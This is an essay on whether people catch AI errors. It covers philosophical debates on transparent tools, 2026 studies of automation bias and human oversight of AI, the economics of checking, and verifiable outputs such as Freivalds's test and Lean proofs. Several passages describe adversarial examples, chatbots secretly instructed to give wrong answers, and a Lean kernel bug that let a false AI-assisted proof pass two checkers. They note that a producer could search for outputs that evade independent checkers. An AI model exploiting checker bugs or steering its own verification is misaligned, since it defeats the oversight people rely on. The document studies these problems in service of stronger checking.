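Wheeler's argument begins with a 2013 experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues on a neural network trained to distinguish pictures of cars from other pictures. When they altered pictures of cars too slightly for people to see, the network classified the pictures as something else. Developers can train a network on such altered pictures, but Wheeler expects other weaknesses to remain, so neural networks will sometimes classify things differently from the people who use them. If a network runs inside a device that its user no longer notices, its classifications may guide the user's actions without the user realising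 it. And if the device counts as part of the user's mind, others may hold the user responsible for those classifications as they would for any unconscious belief.

In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler describes a supermarket trolley with a display on its handle. The original trolley showed which of three health categories a product belonged to, and it changed what shoppers bought. He imagines a version whose network has learned its own categories and shows them as colours. Shoppers would soon respond to the colours without thinking about the display, even when the network had put an unhealthy snack in the healthiest category.

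Wheeler does not want devices to interrupt people constantly. His model for a middle way is the road sign. A driver heading for Edinburgh Castle can follow a sign without slowing down, but she is aware of it and can question it if it seems to point the wrong way.

But she can question the sign only if she has some idea where the castle is. A first-time visitor may notice the sign just as clearly and still follow it in the wrong direction. Making a tool noticeable gives users a chance to check its output, but doesn't give them anything to check it against.

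Wheeler's evidence has a similar gap. Researchers built a device that clips onto a trolley and uses lights to show how far a product has travelled and whether it is organic. A small face shows how the shopper's choices compare with other people's. Shoppers said the device did not disturb them, although it slowed them down. When the face was neutral or negative, they scanned more alternatives. Wheeler takes the slower pace as a sign that shoppers could assess the device critically. But the extra scanning shows them using the device to assess their shopping. To test whether they would also question the device, researchers would have to make it display something false.

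### Staying ready to notice trouble

Naeem and Hauser (2024) reply in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* that people can use AI transparently without adopting its errors. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of its blind wearer, Saira. After a year, she no longer notices the voice and is simply aware that there is a door ahead.

They point out that a poor tool seldom becomes transparent. Amna has an early EarSpeak that doesn't report closed doors. She keeps walking into them, so she has to pay attention to the device. In time she might learn to rely on what it says and draw no conclusions from its silence, so that she uses it reliably even though the device itself is unreliable.

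The example works because Amna discovers each missed door when she hits it. But people judge a tool by the errors they notice, not by all the errors it makes. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 10 percent of its answers and its user notices a tenth of those errors. The user then sees one error per hundred answers, the same as with an assistant that is wrong in only 1 percent of its answers but whose errors are always obvious. The worse assistant could drop out of the user's attention just as easily as the better one.

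Naeem and Hauser also argue that people can detect trouble without constantly watching for it. Someone who seems to see a lion in a dark city street will doubt their eyes, even if they hadn't been thinking about their eyesight. Saira would likewise notice if EarSpeak failed to mention a table she knows is in her kitchen. Naeem and Hauser call this epistemic integration. A person has integrated a reliable way of forming beliefs if they are in a position to notice when it stops being reliable.

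One way to reach this state is to learn how the tool works and when it fails. Saira can do this because she is a computer engineer, but even engineers often cannot explain why a neural network gives a particular answer. The other is to use the tool for so long and for so many purposes that its reports become connected with the user's other beliefs, and a false report is likely to conflict with some of them. Naeem and Hauser set aside a weaker view that a long run of true beliefs can be enough, because a user with only that record could not spot a failure.

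This readiness depends on the user having independent beliefs that a false report would contradict. A cardiologist who has used a surgical AI for years would still object if it suggested cutting a vein that she knows she must protect. But people ask general assistants about subjects they know little about. Suppose Faiza asks a chatbot where deep-sea creatures get their energy. She can reject the answer "sunlight" because she knows that the deep sea is dark, but she may well believe the chatbot if it says that they eat certain rocks. Long use can even weaken this readiness if most of what a user knows about a subject came from the assistant.

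Naeem and Hauser accept that some failures are too subtle for people to detect during transparent use. They recommend that AI systems prone to many such failures make themselves noticeable, so they agree with Wheeler about these systems.

### Strange errors and plausible ones

Wheeler first worried about odd errors, such as a network labelling a subtly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a similar case in which a person called Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought such a mistake should undermine our confidence in Roger's judgement, despite his excellent record.

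An error rate measures how often mistakes happen but not what kinds they are. People can usually judge each other's reliability without being told the kinds, because they know from experience what mistakes people tend to make. They cannot assume that a neural network makes the same kinds.

Some philosophers call mistakes like the one about the panda "strange errors". They come from something in the input that people cannot see or would consider irrelevant, and they would seem wildly wrong to anyone who knew the truth. But a user who doesn't know the truth may not notice anything strange. For example, a medical system's diagnosis of meningitis may look reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the patient has a brain tumour.

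When only a few answers are possible, even a serious error can look normal. Naeem and Hauser discuss altered stop signs that a vision system reads as right-of-way signs. A driver approaching a junction could expect either sign, so the false report doesn't conflict with what the driver expects. Naeem and Hauser argue that a system can be reliable enough despite rare attacks, and that laws against tampering with signs help keep it reliable. This is a good reason not to blame the driver, but it does not help the driver notice the error.

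Odd errors are therefore the easier case for Naeem and Hauser, since a panda on a city street would make most people doubt their device. A mistaken notice period of 30 days is harder to notice because many contracts specify 30 days.

### Conversation with a chatbot

Wheeler thought people would be more likely to notice an assistant they talked to than information projected into their field of view. He treated dialogue with a machine as the opposite of transparency. On that view, chatbots should be among the safer designs.

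In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe how people experienced the chatbots of 2023. A chatbot uses the word "I", seems to think before replying and can answer follow-up questions, so users may treat it as a "quasi-other", the philosopher Don Ihde's term for a device that people relate to somewhat as they would to another person. Users also stop noticing the text box and buttons, much as they stop noticing a hammer while using it. The answers are easy to understand, which is close to what psychologists call processing fluency. Heersmink and colleagues suggest that all this creates a conversational flow that can lead people to trust the answers too much.

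People can thus be fully aware of a chatbot and still not question its answers. Heersmink and colleagues offer an explanation based on how people treat testimony. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people may accept an intelligible statement unless they have reason to doubt it, because such statements normally come from a rational source. Others hold that people need positive reasons to believe a speaker. But a speaker's confidence and clarity can easily seem like such reasons, and a chatbot's false answers can be as clear and confident as its true ones. On either view, people can trust a chatbot more than its reliability warrants.

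The flow of conversation breaks down when an answer looks wrong to the user. In early March 2023, one of the researchers asked ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa*, and it answered 1815. A user who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 would question this, but one who doesn't might simply continue. By July ChatGPT was answering 1502, and chatbots have improved a great deal since, but the example shows that noticing this kind of breakdown requires some knowledge of the subject, whereas anyone can see that a hammer's head is loose. Heersmink and colleagues did not measure how often users notice such errors.

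### What evidence would settle the dispute

Wheeler can agree with Naeem and Hauser that users will notice an absurd error and miss one that contradicts nothing they know. They disagree about fluent, plausible errors that the user knows enough to catch. On Naeem and Hauser's view, a competent user's background readiness will often respond to these errors, while on Wheeler's view the user will often miss them unless something draws attention to the tool.

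A 2019 study described in New Scientist comes close to the case of Otto's altered notebook. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada gave volunteers a list of words to memorise and let them type it out as an aid. When the researchers secretly added a word to the typed list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. This supports Wheeler only weakly, because an extra word on a list does not contradict anything else on it, and the volunteers had good reason to trust a list they had typed themselves.

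Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition can make a false statement more believable even to people who know better, which also suggests that knowledge does not always stop people from accepting one. But their participants judged isolated statements and had no chance to learn how a particular tool tends to fail.

A better test would plant plausible errors in an assistant's answers while people used it for ordinary work. Researchers would record whether users paused, objected or opened the source. They would then tell a similar group to look for errors in the same answers, to see how many they could catch with the knowledge they had. The table gives three hypothetical results.

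| Errors caught in ordinary use | Errors caught when told to look | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | Background readiness works nearly as well as deliberate checking |
| 15% | 80% | Users know enough but do not apply it during smooth use |
| 10% | 15% | Users do not know enough to catch the errors |

The first result would support Naeem and Hauser, and the second would support Wheeler. Researchers would also have to count how often people objected to correct answers. Comparing new users with experienced ones would test whether long use builds the sensitivity that Naeem and Hauser describe. Researchers would need to know whether the experienced users had ever learned which earlier answers were wrong, because users cannot learn what to look for from errors they never discover.

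If the third result were typical, making the assistant more noticeable would achieve little. Users would need an external standard to check against, such as the contract itself.

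## Whether people check AI outputs and what they catch

A user who has the contract can still miss the wrong notice period in three ways. They may never check it. They may check something that couldn't have exposed the error, such as whether the summary agrees with itself. Or they may read clause 14 and fail to see that it contradicts the summary. The number of errors people caught does not show which of these happened, but several experiments published in 2026 help distinguish them.

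### Deciding to check

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the machine but deprives them of the practice they would need to step in when it fails. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick later studied people, including aircraft crews, who used automated aids. They described automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid instead of one's own attention and judgement. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, where they follow the aid despite evidence that it is wrong.

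Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70 percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 669 (75 percent) said they checked its output at least sometimes, and 117 said they always did. About a quarter of the 890 described comparing the output with another source, often through a web search.

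These are self-reports, and the question may have reminded people that they ought to check. Ninety-nine people said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but Kelley and colleagues warn that this can miss errors that are hard to spot. People who did not check said that the task was unimportant, that they had come to trust the tool, or that checking defeated the purpose. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

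Checks can be much rarer when researchers watch people work. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, asked 20 people with no training in data visualisation to make charts with ChatGPT and write down what they learned from them. In 26 of the 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced a chart that was hard or impossible to use, the participant recorded a false conclusion, or both. Yet participants tried to verify the data or the calculations only three times. That count includes only what they typed to ChatGPT, so it leaves out anyone who silently studied a chart, and the people who did check were asking ChatGPT about its own work.

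Doubt was not enough to make people check ChatGPT's output. Eight participants expressed some scepticism, including one who said, "I don't really trust it when it comes to complicated graphs." This participant received a line chart of film budgets and takings over time. Another received a nearly identical chart that showed the opposite trend, because ChatGPT had averaged the films' figures for each year in one chart and added them up in the other. Neither chart looked wrong, and participants mostly reacted to problems they could see. They also had little incentive to check, since everyone received the same $20 gift card.

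### Following wrong advice

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. If it did, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Checking takes a few seconds of addition, so such puzzles are a good test of whether people check an answer when they easily could.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles of this type in experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some randomly chosen trials and the tempting wrong one on the others, with a short explanation each time.

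In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5 percent when its answer was wrong, a loss of 14 (15 in the third experiment). These averages include the many trials in which participants never opened the chatbot. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 79.8 percent of the time. In the second experiment, they did so 74.6 percent of the time without a time limit and 72.3 percent with a 30-second limit.

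These rates overstate the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. Someone who thinks "10 cents", opens the chatbot and reads "10 cents" counts as following wrong advice, even though the advice didn't change their answer. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm because it compares people with and without the chatbot.

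Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. But their participants had no warning that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time, and its errors did not make them warier. Average confidence was 77 percent among people with the chatbot and 65 percent among those without it.

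Money and feedback together helped people reject wrong advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, while everyone else did so 20.0 percent of the time. Even so, they solved only 45.5 percent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 percent when they had no chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and users of an ordinary assistant seldom get either.

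### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who realise that they don't know something have a reason to look it up. An AI's answer can remove that reason without giving them any knowledge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

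In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. A later experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76.

Marcoccia and colleagues then tested whether money would restore people's caution. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder beside every question. The table shows how often people declined and how often they were right; the rest of the time they were wrong.

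| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The money made people with AI consult it less, decline to answer a little more often and give more right answers. But under the payment rule they still lost an average of 6 cents per question, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question.

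When the AI's answer appeared automatically, people declined only 1 percent of questions with no money at stake and 7 percent with money at stake. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

Someone used to an assistant that is usually right has good reason to expect a right answer, and nobody told these participants that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail, so it would be unfair to call them simply careless. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that is usually right, and did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere. Their results show how readily people use an available answer instead of admitting they don't know, but not how often this misleads them in everyday use.

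### Checks that could not have found the error

Anyone who checks the bat-and-ball answer is likely to discover the mistake, but errors in software can survive a good deal of checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests on two, and contained a defect that the tests did not detect on the other two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

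In one task, the program had to total a member's charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would expose it, because the total should be zero and the agent's version would return $50.

Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. The table shows where the other 43 attempts ended.

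| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied tests | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Only six of the 43 failures happened because participants decided not to check further. In 28, participants checked but never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Some reran an old example, and some asked the agent to check its own code. One participant said of two sets of tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, tried it, and found that the program failed.

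People had little sense of which checks had worked. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. They checked beyond the supplied tests no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. Some participants could probably have found such defects from the start, which fits Wheeler's view that capable users miss errors until something draws their attention to the tool. Practice may also explain part of the improvement.

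The extra attention may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Participants may also have checked more than they would at work, because they were in a laboratory wearing glasses that tracked their gaze.

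### Recognising an error

Experts can recognise errors fairly well when conditions favour them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos on their own. They then showed them an AI's scores, some of which they had altered by at least two points on a five-point scale, and asked how far they agreed with each one. For a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one unaltered score, the experts agreed more with the unaltered one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But they had already formed their own opinions and had been told to verify the AI's scores, not copy them.

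People more often see an AI's answer before they have settled on their own. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the source of the error correlations of 0.41 and 0.60 mentioned earlier, compared people with and without such help. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan or whether a chatbot's message was deceptive. Three people answered each question without help, three others with one kind of help, and another three with a second kind. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's answer.

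In one kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. The suggestions appeared in random order, with no sign of which one the model preferred. People answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly without help and 61.7 percent with the suggestions, so the suggestions seem to have made almost no difference.

Shi and colleagues then separated the questions that Sonnet had answered correctly by itself from those it had got wrong. On the questions it got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without help to 20.6 percent with it. On the questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent of the questions, so out of every 1,000 the numbers of right answers from people were:

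| | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | Sonnet right (653 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 127 | 498 | 625 |
| With suggestions | 71 | 546 | 617 |

With suggestions, people gained 48 right answers and lost 56, so their total barely changed. The gains did not help catch the model's errors, because they came on questions the model had already answered correctly. But all 56 losses were on questions the model got wrong, and they made up 44 percent of the corrections people had supplied without help. Someone who always chose the right answer when either the people or the model had it would score 780 without the suggestions and 724 with them.

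The other kind of help shows how an average can mislead a buyer. Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 percent, but their accuracy on questions that Gemini had got wrong by itself fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent.

Offering people alternatives did not solve the problem. On two sets of questions, Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the suggestion Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another was right. Among people who picked a suggestion, only 11 percent chose the right one in one set and 16 percent in the other. They could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they were not deferring to it. Probably either Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or the wrong answer it ranked first also seemed plausible to people.

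These comparisons do not show that the help caused the losses. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and had no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. "Sonnet wrong" also refers to the model's answers when it worked alone, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping. On one of these, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions, and poor advice may account for much of that difference. The experiments with puzzles and film questions did assign advice at random and found that wrong advice made people less accurate. That makes a causal explanation more plausible here, but it does not show how large the effect is.

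### When not checking is reasonable

Checking takes time, and people who use AI to save time cannot check everything. Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the share of errors that the check would catch, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

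A bad restaurant suggestion might cost $20. If one suggestion in twenty is bad, even a perfect check saves only $1 on average, and few people would spend ten minutes to save that. The survey respondents who skipped checks on unimportant tasks reasoned in much the same way, as did several programmers in the hidden-defect study.

More is at stake with the contract summary. Suppose a wrong notice period costs the user $2,000 in extra payments, and finding and reading the relevant clauses takes 15 minutes, worth $15. Suppose also that a check catches 90 percent of obvious errors and 20 percent of subtle ones, such as overlooking an amendment at the back of the contract that changes the notice period. The table compares an early assistant with an improved one that makes far fewer errors, most of them subtle.

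| Per 1,000 summaries | Early assistant | Improved assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 4 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 16 |
| Errors that checking would catch | 76 | 6.8 |
| Average saving from one check | $152 | $13.60 |
| Is a $15 check worth making? | Yes | No |
| Errors that get through | 24 | 20 |

The improved assistant makes 80 percent fewer errors, but its users sensibly stop checking, so the number of errors that get through falls only from 24 to 20. If they kept checking, about 13 would get through. The users are still better off because they save 15 minutes on every contract.

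Checking only the summaries that look wrong takes less work, but it mainly catches obvious errors, which the improved assistant seldom makes. The model's own confidence is also an imperfect guide. Shi and colleagues used measures of confidence to decide whether to accept the people's answer or the model's, in 260 combinations of questions, measures and sources of answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was more accurate overall.

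Not checking is harder to defend when someone else bears the loss. A consultant who doesn't check a footnote saves ten minutes, but the client and the public may be harmed if the source does not exist. Larger potential losses also strengthen the case for checking. With the improved assistant in the table, a $15 check becomes worthwhile once an error would cost more than about $2,200.

The calculation also requires users to know how often the assistant is wrong, which they can learn only by checking. Someone who stops checking because the assistant has been reliable will not find out if it starts making more errors, either because it has gotten worse or because their contracts have gotten harder. If a check caught every error, spending $15 on one to avoid a $2,000 loss would be worthwhile whenever more than 0.75 percent of summaries were wrong. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate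 was lower, a user would have to check about 400 similar summaries and find no errors. Few individuals will do that, but a large firm or the assistant's developer could.

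## Results that can be checked without trusting their producer

A user does not need to know how often an assistant is wrong if each answer is easy to check and the check never misses an error. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Finding them takes some searching, but if the assistant answers 89 and 97, the user can multiply them in under a minute. This check works even if the assistant is dishonest or faulty, because the product is the same whoever proposed the numbers.

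Many other problems, including the SAT problems described earlier, are much easier to check than to solve. People can accept results for these problems from any producer, however unreliable, if a simple, separate checker confirms each result.

### Programs that check programs

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, gave this idea an exact form. Their program checker receives a program P, which is supposed to solve some problem, and one input x. The checker may toss coins, and it may run P on other inputs. For any number k that the user chooses, it has to meet two conditions:

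- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P's answer to x with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P's answer to x is wrong, the checker rejects P with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If program P is right about input x but wrong about some other input, the checker may accept or reject P's answer for x. Acceptance is therefore evidence only for that answer, and P may still be wrong on other inputs. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than any known program for the problem. This requirement rules out a checker that simply solves the problem again, which might repeat P's mistake.

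A checker can get useful evidence about a program by questioning the program itself. Suppose P claims that two networks, G and H, have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick G or H, shuffles the labels of the one it picked, and asks P whether the result has the same structure as G. If P is right on every input, its answers will always match the coin. But if G and H have the same structure, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so P's answers will match only about half the time, and twenty tosses would almost certainly expose the false claim. Roxanne also relied on the gauge she was testing, but none of its readings could have counted against it.

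### Freivalds's test

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple way to check matrix multiplication, which much scientific software performs constantly. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Let A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8), where the semicolon starts a new row. Their product is (19 22; 43 50), but suppose a faulty program returns C = (19 22; 43 51).

The checker picks a random vector r whose entries are all 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If r is (0, 1), for example, B times r is the second column of B, (6, 8). Multiplying A by that gives 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 and 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. C times r is (22, 51), so the test exposes the error. There are four possible vectors:

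| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

A wrong product of any size passes one round at most half the time. To see why, suppose column j of C contains an error, and pair up the possible vectors so that the two in each pair differ only in entry j. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 adds column j of the true product to one side of the comparison and column j of C to the other. Those columns differ, so the two sides can't match both before and after the change, and at most one vector in each pair can pass.

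A wrong product therefore has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds, while a correct one always passes. In Han's terms, a pass multiplies the odds that the product is right by at least a million, however unreliable its producer. For two 1,000×1,000 matrices, 20 rounds of the test take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the usual method of computing the product, though for 2×2 matrices the test is no quicker than multiplying them again.

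The checker has to generate the random vectors itself. If the vector (1, 0) were available to the program in advance, the program could return (19 0; 43 0) and pass every round, because multiplying by (1, 0) leaves out the second column. After receiving C, the checker should draw a new vector for every round. A user who lets the assistant that did the multiplication also supply the "random" vectors is letting it control the check of its own work.

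### Answers that come with a certificate

In Freivalds's test, the producer supplies only the answer. For other problems, the producer can make the check easier by also supplying a certificate, extra output that proves this particular answer correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) uses the term in its title for programs that produce a certificate every time they run. The user, or a short program, then checks that the certificate proves the answer.

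Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two tables so that no two enemies sit together. If a program answers that this is possible, the certificate is a seating plan, and the host can check that it separates every pair of enemies. If the program answers that it is impossible, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests in which each is an enemy of the next. For example, Ann and Ben might be enemies, along with Ben and Cal, Cal and Dee, Dee and Eve, and Eve and Ann. These guests would have to alternate between tables, which puts Ann, Cal and Eve at the same one. But Eve and Ann are enemies, so no plan can work. Mehlhorn's lecture slides on certifying algorithms use the abstract version of this problem, with two colours in place of the tables.

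Every impossible case provably contains such a ring, but the host doesn't need to know that. A faulty program might fail to find a ring or return one in which two neighbours are friends, and the host would see that the certificate was missing or false.

An error in its own software gave Mehlhorn's group a practical reason to care about this. The group's algorithm library, LEDA, included a program for deciding whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, the program's error came to light only after years of intensive use. With certificates, a "yes" comes with a layout for such a drawing and a "no" with one of two small patterns that always force a crossing, so a wrong answer can't pass just because it looks plausible.

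Mehlhorn knew of more than 50 certifying algorithms and asked whether every problem has one. Some certificates are inconveniently long. If a SAT problem has a solution, the solution is the certificate, but if it has none, the certificate is a proof that every assignment fails, which can be far longer than the problem.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Proof assistants apply the same idea to mathematics. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the kernel of Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. The kernel is a small component that must accept a proof before it counts. Everything else, including whatever found the proof, can be large, opaque and unreliable, because the kernel should reject a bad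 step.

Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most research. Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

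AI models then began to find new theorems as well as formalise old ones. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the proof was ready on 18 October and had a Lean version a day later. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. Tao (2026) observed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that their paper still needed work before it would read as a professionally written proof. Rewriting it would help readers understand the result, but they can trust the result before then because the proof also has a Lean version.

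Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released the same day, is the extreme case. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts Alpöge's proof with a human author's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, also released on 20 November. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft. Mathematicians could rely on Alpöge's proof sooner, even though no one had read it, because they could check it without reading it.

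### What remains to be trusted

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained what such a check involves in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. He lists four questions: whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

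Even compiling can be hard to do independently. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so he compiled the code on a machine that Anthropic gave him access to. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code and all obtained the same exported proof.

Buzzard's question about the kernel came up in practice in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving even numbers and turning each odd number n into 3n + 1. The kernel accepted the invalid disproof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel did not check part of an unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. De Moura,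 who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported.

Lean users guard against such bugs by running separately written checkers, but this failure shows two ways those checkers can accept the same false proof as the official kernel. One checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design. Another, nanoda, did check the part that the kernel skipped, but a week-old version of it accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug.

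Two unrelated bugs would almost never let the same accidental error through, but the kernel never inspected this proof's false step and the old nanoda accepted it. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the proof appeared just after someone reported nanoda's bug, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Multiplying the two checkers' small failure rates, as one would for independent errors, is misleading when the producer can search for whatever gets past both. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, though he reports that AI made such bugs much easier to find in 2026.

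A stronger set of checkers tested the Riemann proof: the official kernel, several third-party programs written in different programming languages, and two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, that come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. These guarantees assume that set theory is consistent, so they rest on something outside the system, as Gödel's theorem would lead us to expect. Huxiu's *Lean社区通过“形式化验证* (2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche, and Claude also helped Alpöge find the proof. This shared origin would have been a serious weakness if con-leche had been the only checker, but checkers from elsewhere also accepted the proof.

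### A correct proof of the wrong statement

No kernel can check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean includes 0 in the natural numbers, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

A formalization error that makes a statement false tends to get noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound kernel. It is more dangerous when the error makes the statement easier to prove. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of changing "greater than 2" to "equal to 4" in the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. No prime equals 4, so the new statement is vacuously true, and the kernel accepts a short proof of it.

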